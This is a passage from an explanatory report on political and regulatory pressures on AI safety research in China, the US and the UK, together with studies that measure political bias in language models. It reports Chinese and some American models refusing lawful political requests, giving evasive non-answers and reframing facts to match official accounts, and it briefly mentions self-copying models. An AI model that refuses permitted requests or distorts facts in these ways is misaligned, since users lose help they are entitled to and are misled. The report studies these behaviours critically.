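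These limits appear to target the movement of technology rather than political speech. A DeepSeek engineer who praised the party would presumably still need permission to attend a conference in California. But a researcher who needs an official's approval for every trip, and perhaps for a child's holiday, has an extra reason not to publish anything that might annoy that official. This effect is plausible, but the press accounts do not describe a safety researcher who held back a finding for this reason.

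The restrictions fall on the people foreign researchers most want to question. The engineers who built a frontier model know which tests they ran and which results surprised them, and they may mention things in conversation that they would leave out of a paper. Bloomberg expects some ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Those who leave could speak more freely, but they would no longer know what happens inside Chinese laboratories.

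Chinese and foreign scholars have continued to meet. The Tsinghua scholars held their Munich meetings in February 2026, and in July the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American scholar Alondra Nelson took part in Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai. China also has an official partner for foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a self-declared counterpart to the American and British testing bodies. The Munich and Shanghai meetings took place before the exit rules took effect, so they don't show how much contact will continue under those rules.

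The United States has also restricted exchanges, through the visa policy that a court suspended in July and, briefly, by limiting access to models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models on security grounds, but the department later lifted the restriction, according to *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. While such a restriction lasts, foreign researchers cannot check the developer's claims about those models.

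### The proposed export controls

Chinese open-weight models have so far allowed outsiders to check many safety claims without anyone's permission. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that could affect this. Their draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defence and other highly sensitive settings. It could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading abilities or with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

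The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", a recognised safety argument for limiting open weights. The controls would also help China compete with the United States, which has long denied it the most advanced chips.

The draft is milder than it first appears. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and paid online connections, and companies releasing open-source models would get a licence automatically. On 22 October the account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

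Outsiders will lose more if licences for the largest models stop being automatic. A researcher who has the weights can run a model without the company's filters, examine its internal workings and repeat a test on the same version a year later. A researcher with only online access can just ask questions and read the answers, and the company can change the model or block the researcher's account. If officials could refuse a licence after seeing what a model does, they could cite safety to keep foreigners from getting an embarrassing model.

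## Academic freedom compared across countries

American officials have stopped a testing centre from publishing reports, and Chinese officials have made political content part of safety law. Comparing how much the two countries limit research is hard without a measure that treats both alike. For universities, the broadest such measure is the Academic Freedom Index, which covers 179 countries and territories. Political scientists at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany and the V-Dem Institute in Sweden publish it every year. It measures how free scholars are to research, teach, exchange ideas and publish without outside interference.

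### How experts score a country

The index measures practice rather than law, since officials can ignore a freedom that a constitution guarantees. For the 2026 edition, 2,357 scholars answered standard questions about countries they know, rating five indicators on a scale from 0 to 4. Three concern individuals: freedom to research and teach, freedom to exchange and publish findings, and freedom of academic and cultural expression. The other two concern universities. Institutional autonomy is a university's power to govern itself without undue interference from the state or other outsiders. Campus integrity is the absence of surveillance and security intrusions on campus and in online teaching.

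Two experts can agree about the facts and still give different ratings because one marks more strictly. The Academic Freedom Index corrects for this by having every expert rate the same hypothetical cases, and some experts also rate several real countries. Suppose one expert gives a hypothetical case a 2 where most others give it a 3. A statistical model then treats that expert's 2s elsewhere as roughly equal to other experts' 3s. The model also estimates how reliable each expert is compared with the rest. A country's rating for a given year usually draws on more than five experts.

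The model combines the five indicators into one score between 0 and 1, with a range that widens when the evidence is uncertain. The team advises readers not to say which of two countries is freer if their ranges overlap.

Academic freedom fell in 50 countries between 2015 and 2025 and rose in nine. These counts include only countries whose scores changed by at least 0.1 and whose ranges for the two years did not overlap. Germany's score fell by less than 0.1, so it is not included. The direction of change is also a poor guide to how much academic freedom a country has. Academic freedom has improved in Bahrain and declined in the United States, but Bahrain still ranks in the bottom fifth, well below the United States.

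The 2026 report charts the scores and groups the countries into bands by rank. Eight countries with an interest in AI stood as follows at the end of 2025.

| Country | Band | Place among 179 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Top 10–20% | 19th to 36th |
| United Kingdom | Top 40–50% | 73rd to 91st |
| United States | Bottom 30–40% | 108th to 125th |
| Singapore | Bottom 30–40% | 108th to 125th |
| India | Bottom 10–20% | 144th to 161st |
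| Russia | Bottom 10–20% | 144th to 161st |
| United Arab Emirates | Bottom 10–20% | 144th to 161st |
| China | Bottom 10% | 162nd to 179th |

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, because when many countries have similar scores, a slight change in one country's score can move it many places. Two countries in the same band may also restrict quite different things. The United States and Singapore share a band, but a scholar could find some subjects easier to study in the United States and others easier in Singapore.

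### The fall in American university autonomy

The American decline is steepest in institutional autonomy. On the scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means moderate autonomy and 3 means substantial, American universities scored 3.3 in 2019. They scored 2.4 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, according to *The Autonomy of Universities in the USA Falls Far Behind Peer Group*, a summary from FAU, the German university that helps run the index. The average for comparable Western countries fell only slightly over the decade and is just under 3. Autonomy also fell in Hungary, India and Türkiye, but over longer periods.

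More than half of the decline in American academic freedom came before Donald Trump returned to office. The index team attributes that part mainly to state governments, which began to interfere more in university governance, teaching and hiring around 2020. In 2025 the federal government froze or ended thousands of research grants, made funding depend on compliance with its demands, and tried to use university accreditors for political ends. Courts have since blocked some of these measures, including a cap on National Institutes of Health payments for universities' overhead costs.

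The experts who rate universities are scholars, and in 2025 many of the American ones were watching colleagues lose grants. They may have been alarmed enough to give lower ratings than the facts justified. Asking experts to rate hypothetical cases can show that one of them is always strict, but it cannot easily correct for a whole profession becoming more worried about one country. Still, officials did cancel the grants and impose the conditions, so alarm is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 3.3 to 1.7.

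### Does autonomy protect researchers?

The index team focused on autonomy because it thinks self-governing universities can protect scholars whose work offends the government. A government that picks a university's leaders or controls its money can steer research without arresting anyone. As evidence, the team averaged each country's scores for 2000 to 2025 and found a correlation of 0.91 between institutional autonomy and freedom to research and teach, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

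University autonomy and scholars' individual freedom clearly go together, but something else could cause both. A government that jails journalists will probably also control universities and harass professors. Individual freedom could also protect autonomy, if scholars who can speak freely are better at defending their universities. An average over 26 years cannot show which changed first. Researchers would have to follow countries over time to see whether autonomy usually falls before individual freedom does.

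The ratings also come from the same pool of experts. An expert who thinks badly of a government may mark it down on every question, which would raise the correlation even if the two freedoms had little to do with each other. Let h be the share of the variation in both sets of scores that comes from such general impressions, and let ρ be the correlation between the real conditions. If the impressions are unrelated to the real conditions, then

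observed correlation = h + (1 − h) × ρ

If general impressions supplied half the variation in the experts' scores (h = 0.5), two unrelated freedoms would still appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the observed correlation of 0.91 would imply a true correlation of 0.82. General impressions would have to supply 91% of the variation to produce the whole observed correlation, which is hard to believe. The experts have therefore probably detected a real connection, though they may have overstated it. The formula cannot show whether autonomy causes the freedom.

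### What researchers say they have done

Surveys measure self-censorship more directly, because researchers report their own choices. In early 2026, researchers at Arizona State University asked a random sample from SciOPS, a standing panel of American academic scientists, what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. The 280 respondents came from 131 universities and worked in fields that included biology, public health and computer science.

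*Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) reports that 47% of the US researchers surveyed had reframed a research topic and 36% had abandoned plans for at least one. It was also found that 43% had told students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public. The survey team's article, republished by Techdirt as *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, gives the first two figures as almost half and more than a third. SciOPS reports that 55% had edited keywords in research proposals.

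Some of these actions matter much more to a reader than others. Someone who deletes a word from a grant application may still do the same study. Reframing could be equally harmless, or it could change the research question. When a project is abandoned, readers can't see what is missing. The survey does not separate people who dropped a project because they feared punishment from those who expected no funding for it.

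With 280 answers, chance alone could move the figures by about six percentage points either way. The respondents were also strongly opposed to the government, with 85% calling the changes in science policy "very negative". People that unhappy may be more likely to describe a change of plan as self-censorship.

A larger survey that asked a narrower question found less avoidance. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger and McCracken, 2026) reports answers from 4,003 researchers in autumn 2025. By then, 21 states had laws limiting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender, and in some cases climate change or foreign relations. Of all respondents, 20% had avoided some research topic because of state laws or policies, compared with 29% of respondents in those 21 states. The laws mostly concern teaching, so some scholars had evidently become more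 cautious than the laws required. A few respondents supported the laws or thought they had improved academic freedom.

The best comparable evidence on China comes from scholars who live elsewhere. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) reports a 2018 survey emailed to 1,967 social scientists who studied China from universities and think tanks in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Of these, 562 (28.6%) completed it. About 9% of respondents had been "invited to tea" (questioned by the authorities) in the previous ten years. About 5% had had trouble getting a visa, and 12 people believed that China had banned them. Among those who used archives, 26% had been refused access.

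Many more researchers had adjusted their work than had been in trouble. At some point in their careers, 48.9% had described a project differently while in China, 23.7% had shifted a project's focus away from its most sensitive aspects, and 15.5% had abandoned a project. Two-thirds thought their research was sensitive, although most had never received any direct sign that it was. Vulnerable researchers were more cautious. Among Chinese citizens working abroad, 34.7% had shifted a project's focus, compared with 22.1% of others, and graduate students were about twice as likely as full professors to have done so.

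| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Dropped or avoided a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciOPS | 280 US scientists | Since January 2025, for fear of consequences | 36% |
| Ruediger and McCracken | 4,003 US researchers | Because of state laws or policies | 20% |
| Greitens and Truex | 562 China scholars outside mainland China | Ever, to manage political sensitivity in China | 15.5% |

The table does not show that American scientists are less free than people who study China. The American respondents depend for money, and often for their jobs, on the government they are worried about. Most of the China scholars could go home, and some could switch to sources outside China. Scholars inside China, who have the most to lose, did not take part. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes self-censorship among them too, and attributes it to Communist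 Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from peers. It also reports that foreign scholars' access to China has shrunk, so the 2018 figures may be too low for today.

Some of Greitens and Truex's respondents had avoided a subject or a trip to protect the people they would have interviewed, who could not leave the country, and did not regard this self-censorship as cowardice. Many thought it acceptable to choose their words carefully in China, but they universally objected to changing a conclusion. Even so, 70% of respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field. One pointed out that published work on China was often very critical, but that nobody could know how many articles scholars had never submitted.

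### Intimidation, imitation and career selection

Matias, a Cornell professor who filed a statement for the researchers in the visa lawsuit, describes three ways a threat can change a field. The most direct is intimidation, in which people drop a subject because they fear what officials will do to them. Vague threats can be especially effective because nobody knows exactly which work is safe. Greitens and Truex suggest that occasional visa refusals may constrain someone even more than a permanent ban, since a person who is already banned has nothing left to lose.

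Caution spreads by imitation to researchers whom no official has threatened. They see colleagues avoiding a subject and conclude that sensible researchers avoid it. Suppose that in a department of ten, one person would drop a topic out of fear, a second would drop it after seeing one colleague do so, a third after seeing two, and so on. All ten drop the topic, although only the first was afraid, and nobody would have dropped it if that person had carried on. Officials in China seem to use personal connections in a similar way. In the 2018 survey, 12% of respondents said that someone had warned a colleague about the sensitivity of their research, and 9% had received a warning themselves.

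Career selection takes longer and is harder to notice. Even employers who follow fair rules prefer candidates with more talks, grants and papers. Matias describes an early-career computer scientist in online safety, under the pseudonym Blake, who avoided giving talks abroad for fear of detention or deportation and shifted to other research. A hiring committee comparing Blake with a rival in a safer field would see only a shorter record. After a few rounds of hiring, people who never worked on the risky subject hold the senior posts and choose the next generation of researchers.

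The evidence for this last effect is mostly indirect. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) describes a working paper that found a third of young scientists planning academic research careers changed their minds in spring 2025. They had several possible reasons, including funding cuts, so the figure cannot show how many did so because of limits on speech, or which subjects lost the most people.

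### The visa policy for people accused of censorship

The State Department justified the visa policy that worried Blake by saying that foreigners were censoring Americans. Examples in its internal memo of May 2025 included threatening to arrest people over posts on American platforms, fining platforms or detaining their staff for failing to remove content, and demanding users' private data. Two months later the department revoked the visas of a Brazilian supreme court judge, several of his colleagues and members of their families. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power in this way.

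In December 2025 the department went much further. Just after the European Commission fined the platform X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States. Only one of them, Thierry Breton, had been a senior European official. Imran Ahmed ran the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which reports on hate and disinformation online. Clare Melford ran the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. The other two led HateAid, a German charity that helps people who suffer online abuse. Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident, and another court blocked his detention.

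Rubio warned others in the field to "reverse course". Many noncitizens took the warning seriously, according to statements that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research filed in its lawsuit. Some refused to put their names to the coalition's report on the state of their field. Members living in the United States skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared being refused re-entry. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, said the policy had led her to censor her writing and public speaking. At some events, people stopped signing in or keeping notes.

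The government replied that these were voluntary choices based on unfounded anxiety. At the hearing, its lawyer said that someone with no link to a foreign government who merely argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". When the judge asked how that fitted the December cases, the lawyer said he did not have the full records. Boasberg found that the government had not tied any of the private researchers and charity leaders to the use of foreign state power. He thought the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because a foreigner who wanted platforms to remove less content had no comparable reason to worry.

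The July ruling that suspended the policy did not decide whether the government may exclude any particular person. The judge also refused a broader order against retaliation because he thought the risk was too hypothetical. According to the immigration law firm Fragomen, people should not lose visas over this kind of work while the suspension lasts, but officials still check most applicants' social media. The firm expected the State Department to appeal, but in late October the plaintiffs' published list of filings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still showed none. By then, the judge had granted part of the coalition's request to clarify his order and asked for further argument on the rest.

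The effect on AI safety research depends on its subject. A foreign researcher who tests whether a chatbot spreads false claims about elections could easily fall under the State Department's instructions to visa officers, which covered work on misinformation. One who tests whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen probably would not, though the instructions also named "compliance", a broad term. China's travel limits on AI specialists, by contrast, do not seem to depend on the traveller's opinions.

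### Are researchers themselves the censors?

American officials have some grounds for complaining that some online safety research leads to censorship. A news site can lose advertising because of a disinformation rating, and Ahmed's group urged advertisers and platforms to act on its findings. If a platform removes lawful posts as a result, it silences the people who wrote them, and it hardly matters to them that a charity started the process. Researchers' definitions of misinformation can also be wrong or politically one-sided.

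The usual reply is that these researchers can only persuade, since platforms decide what to remove and advertisers decide where to spend their money. The coalition's lawyers, in the Knight Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, accuse Trump and his allies of recasting research and fact-checking as "censorship". Boasberg took a similar view, that reports, petitions and advocacy are protected speech whatever officials call them. The reply is strongest as an argument against deporting the researchers, and weaker as a defence of any particular rating, which critics can fairly attack for inaccuracy.

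A wider version of the argument is that most academics at universities share liberal values, and colleagues with other opinions keep quiet for fear of harming their reputations and careers. More autonomy would then make this worse by protecting the majority from outside correction. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), the psychologist Cory Clark says that scientists avoid findings that might reflect badly on historically oppressed groups, and advise their peers not to study such topics. Her research found more self-censorship among men, older scholars and conservatives.

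The Academic Freedom Index team cites its correlation of 0.91 in response, but this is poor evidence because it mostly reflects the difference between countries such as Belarus and Belgium. The complaint is about universities in countries where autonomy is already high, and testing it would require comparing institutions within one country. The index also defines institutional autonomy as freedom from outsiders, so a department that punished dissent on its own could still score well.

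The surveys give the complaint some support. When Greitens and Truex asked what affected people's research and publications, 41% said that the pressures of tenure and promotion were very important, compared with 20% for political pressure from China. Tenure and promotion pressures are not necessarily political, but they show how much power colleagues have over what a scholar studies. In a survey of American political scientists reported by Times Higher Education, 42% felt less free to discuss diversity and inclusion than before Trump's return, and 8% felt more free, which indicates that some scholars had felt constrained before.

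Colleagues and governments have different powers over researchers. A hostile colleague can block a paper or a job, but the researcher can try elsewhere. A government can deport a foreign researcher, which a colleague cannot do. Pressure from the government does not cancel out pressure from colleagues, because if each discourages a different set of findings, readers lose both. A policy meant to correct academic bias would have to make it safer to publish the neglected findings, and excluding researchers with the opposite view does not do that.

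### What the scores cannot say about AI safety

The index gives each country one score for all academic subjects. The recent American pressure has fallen heavily on fields such as gender studies and environmental justice, so a lower national score does not show that anyone has interfered with tests of AI models. The Fudan scientists published their finding on self-copying models even though China ranks in the bottom tenth. Britain ranks much higher, but bias and freedom of speech were removed from the AI Security Institute's agenda.

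Much AI safety research takes place outside universities, but the index does not rate AI companies or government laboratories. The 2026 edition covers events only to the end of 2025, so it does not reflect the order that silenced the American testing centre in June 2026. The surveys do not fill the gap either. The SciOPS sample included computer scientists, but its published results do not show separate figures for people who study AI safety. A useful survey would ask those people which tests they had considered and dropped, and it would have to include company staff and promise them anonymity.

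A country's academic freedom score may not be a reliable guide to the quality of its research. Lars Lott, who works on the index, and Lutz Bornmann compared research performance and academic freedom across countries in a 2025 study that the Academic Freedom Index team lists among its publications. Such comparisons have the same problem as the correlation with autonomy, because rich democracies tend to have both free universities and well-funded laboratories. Research performance also doesn't measure honesty about bad news. A country can produce many highly cited AI papers while its researchers avoid a few questions, and the missing papers would barely affect the total.

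A low academic freedom score is therefore a reason to look for missing subjects, but only a weak reason to doubt a particular result. Someone reading a Chinese paper on biological misuse learns more by repeating its test than by looking up China's score. The score is more useful for explaining why research on a subject is missing. If no university in a country has published anything on how its police use AI, a score near the bottom makes fear a more likely explanation than lack of interest.

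## Measuring political bias in AI models

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it about facts that a government dislikes and see whether it hides them. Agreeing on which answers are biased is harder. China requires public chatbots to uphold official values, and the United States has told its agencies to buy only models that meet its definition of neutrality. Researchers who test for bias in either country must therefore choose between the government's standard and one it may reject.

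### What a bias test counts

Political bias in a model is a systematic lean, omission or refusal in its answers on political matters. Researchers measure it in several ways, and each relies on a disputable standard of comparison.

| Measure | What it counts | Standard it needs | What people can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Requests the model declines | A view of which requests deserve an answer | Whether the refusal is censorship or reasonable caution |
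| Factual error | False statements | An answer key | Who writes the key for contested events |
| Omission | Important facts left out | A list of facts a good answer must contain | Which facts are important |
| Slant | Wording or emphasis that favours one side | A description of a neutral answer | Where the middle lies |
| Unequal treatment | Different answers to matched requests | Two requests that deserve the same treatment | Whether the two cases are really alike |

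Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a matched pair in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to help organise a lawful petition. Kimi offered a practical plan when the request concerned a Canadian city, but when they changed the place names to Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

To score the pair for refusal, an answer counts as 1 if the model declined and 0 if it helped. The Chinese request scores 1 and the Canadian one 0, a difference of 1. The difference would be 0 if the model had refused both requests or neither, and −1 if it had refused only the Canadian one. The average difference over many pairs is the gap between the two refusal rates. The study's four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China and 24.0% of the matching foreign ones, an average difference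 of about 0.62. They must therefore have treated the two requests differently in at least 62% of pairs.

Other measures would score the same pair differently. Kimi told the user that Chinese citizens have the right to express opinions in accordance with the law. That statement might pass a test for factual errors. On a test for omissions, the answer could lose points for not mentioning that officials sometimes punish petitioners, but only if the answer key included that fact.

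Even the refusal score measures bias only if the two requests deserve the same response. Organising a petition is riskier in China than in Canada, so a refusal might be meant partly to protect the user. The four American models in the experiment refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set elsewhere. Chinese content rules do not explain why an American company would want its model to refuse these requests.

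### Censorship or weak ability

A model may give a bad answer about Chinese politics because its developer restricted it or because the model is not very capable. Pan and Xu (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones, including three versions of GPT. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. For most models, they asked each question 100 times in separate conversations.

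When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu also measured how often answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts. The rate was about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

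That answer could be a fabrication meant to hide the truth or an ordinary mistake by a model with little information about Liu. Pan and Xu therefore marked 30 of the questions as less sensitive. If the Chinese models were just weaker, or their developers had built them for different customers, they should have done badly on those questions too, but the gap in refusals was much smaller there.

The length of the answers is further evidence of this. Pan and Xu's supporting data give average lengths, excluding refusals, for two sets of questions. At its lowest randomness setting, DeepSeek averaged 425 characters per answer on the full set and 602 on the less sensitive questions, a 42% increase. GPT-3.5's average rose only 7%, from 513 to 550. DeepSeek could evidently write at length about Chinese politics, and did so more readily on safer topics. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*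 had similarly concluded that earlier models came close to ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

The less sensitive questions also rest on a contested baseline. Pan and Xu chose them by judgement and checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on their topics. They include questions about Xi Jinping and the Great Chinese Famine, on which the official account is easy to find. A model could do well by repeating that account, so a long answer to one of these questions is evidence of ability but not of neutrality.

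Pan and Xu also compared languages, because decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese text that developers use for training. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The language comparison is imperfect because some translations changed the political tone. For example, the English list has "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre", while the Chinese list has the blander "June Fourth incident". This does not affect the comparison between Chinese and American models, which received the same wording in each language.

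Pan and Xu acknowledge that their results do not prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the content rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins could also explain why it refused less often. The study's newest models date from early 2025, so its percentages describe products that many people no longer use.

### Changing only the country or the activity

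Liu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. They tested four Chinese models, four American models and two small open-weight models. They wrote requests as if from an ordinary citizen about 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage. For each policy, they varied the place (China, a foreign democracy or an invented town), the user's stance (for or against the government) and the activity (organising other people or writing alone). The resulting 216 political requests were all lawful and nonviolent.

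In one request, for instance, the user wanted help organising a peaceful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan to support the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. The foreign version replaced the cities with Lyon and Marseille and the Chinese government with the French one. In the version that involved no other people, the user wanted help researching and writing a brief.

| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign country | Refused, set in an invented town |
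|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The invented towns show that the Chinese models were not reacting to place names in general. They reacted specifically to China.

The models also refused requests to organise more often than requests to write, even when the request supported the government. Across all three settings, they refused 23.6% of requests to write in support of the government and 53.7% of requests to organise in support of it. For opposition, the figures were 41.7% and 65.7%. Refusals rose more from writing to organising than from support to opposition. Earlier research on Chinese social media found the same priority among censors, who tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Requests to organise non-political events, such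 as a blood drive, increased refusals by only eight percentage points.

Concern for the user's safety cannot explain all of this. In a quarter of the requests set in China, a user acting alone wanted help writing in support of the government, and refusing such a request seems unlikely to protect anyone. The Chinese models refused an average of 86.1% of the requests set in China, so even if they refused all the others, they must have refused at least 44% of these.

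Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four completed the task, and they correctly classified 95.2% of the critical writing requests as involving no mobilisation. These models often refused both kinds of request even though they could tell criticism from mobilisation, so lack of ability does not explain the refusals either.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the models' political responses were evasive without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

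A simpler comparison in the same study shows why these matched requests matter. Liu and colleagues tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. It was larger by 18.4 percentage points, but randomly relabelling the models produced a difference at least that big about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models. A finding that one country's models are "more censored" can therefore depend heavily on which models the tester picked.

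### When models reframe

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that distort political facts without openly refusing to answer. They tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, on 200 politically sensitive pictures and some text-only questions. They scored refusal separately from reframing, which they defined as advancing the government's official account. For example, a model reframes if it describes the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade.

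Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Reframing rose with each one, from 4.8% of responses to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 2.0% over the first three generations and then rose to 4.6%. Counting only refusals would make the newest model look less censored than the oldest. The trend does not show what Alibaba intended, because the later models were somewhat larger and the last had a different design.

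Reframing is also much harder to measure than refusal. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of reframed answers, so Yang and colleagues used two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to grade all 21,708 responses. The Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as the others by Claude's grades, but only 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's. Three human experts who graded a sample of 200 responses got almost the same ratio as GPT-5.5. With only two non-Chinese models in the study, the difference could still be due to chance.

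The experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals, but their agreement on which were reframed was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Both AI graders missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered reframed, so the true rates of reframing may be higher than the published ones. One of the five researchers used a pseudonym, which may be a sign that the subject is sensitive even for people at American universities.

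Asking in Chinese instead of English increased reframing in every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. Training text probably explains part of this. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers further trained a model on text scripted by the Chinese state. After 64,000 examples, its answers described China as democratic, while the original model's described it as an autocracy. The researchers could not retrain closed models, so they compared those models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English one 68.8% of the time.

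American models can thus pick up a government's views without any order from that government. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises research that found that major American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic leaders. A bias test can show that a model behaves this way, but to find out why, researchers need to know how the developer trained it.

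### How governments set the standard

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". The order limits federal agencies to language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. Its main justification is that developers had sacrificed accuracy to such goals. It cites an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders, which was a failure by almost any standard.

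The order applies to what the government buys, so a company may still sell a slanted model to everyone else. It did not include a test for neutrality. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December, procurement guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as usage policies and model descriptions. This left agencies to judge neutrality largely from what vendors tell them.

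A buyer is entitled to ask for an accurate and impartial product, and the order as written forbids slant in either direction. The risk is that politicians decide whether a model has met a vague standard. A developer that wants federal contracts has much more reason to worry about answers that would annoy the current administration than about answers that would please it.

The AI Action Plan told NIST to cut references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to look for problems. The plan presented this as a way to protect free speech and keep "social engineering" out of AI. Supporters can argue that a developer who treats misinformation as a risk may train a model to suppress lawful opinions. However, a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date is faulty whatever one's politics, and a company that follows the edited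 guide has one less reminder to check for such errors.

British ministers took bias and freedom of speech off the AI Security Institute's agenda so that it would concentrate on serious security threats, including weapons, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse. Unlike the American government, they did not define what counts as neutral output from a model. British universities and companies can still study political bias by their own standards, but the institute, which has the best access to unreleased models of any public body, does not.

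Before it stopped publishing, CAISI measured one kind of political bias, how often Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. The Action Plan presented this work, like the changes to NIST's framework, as a way to protect free speech. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched far more talking points in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with the language effect that academic researchers have found.

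CAISI tested only for one government's narratives, so an American model that repeated the White House's claims without question would do very well. American officials also had a reason to want bad news about Chinese models, so CAISI's figures need support from researchers outside the government. Studies by Pan and Xu and by Liu and colleagues provide some support for the general finding that political restrictions affect Chinese models' answers, but neither checked CAISI's percentages.

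### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic published bias tests in the months between the order and the procurement guidance. The timing suggests they had federal customers in mind, but Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, before the order.

OpenAI staff wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified it, expressed a political opinion as the model's own, covered only one side or refused without good reason. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than its earlier ones.

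OpenAI's strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers from the models than its strongly worded conservative ones. This could mean that the models echo liberal users more readily, or that the liberal questions were more provocative. In one pair, the liberal user asks about "racist border militarization" and the conservative user says the country is "being invaded". There is no neutral way to decide whether those phrases are equally strong.

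OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, that rate could be nearly 1%. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI designed the test mainly for American English and used its own definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred readers to this evaluation and called the company a leader in the field, but gave no new scores.

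Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
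| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

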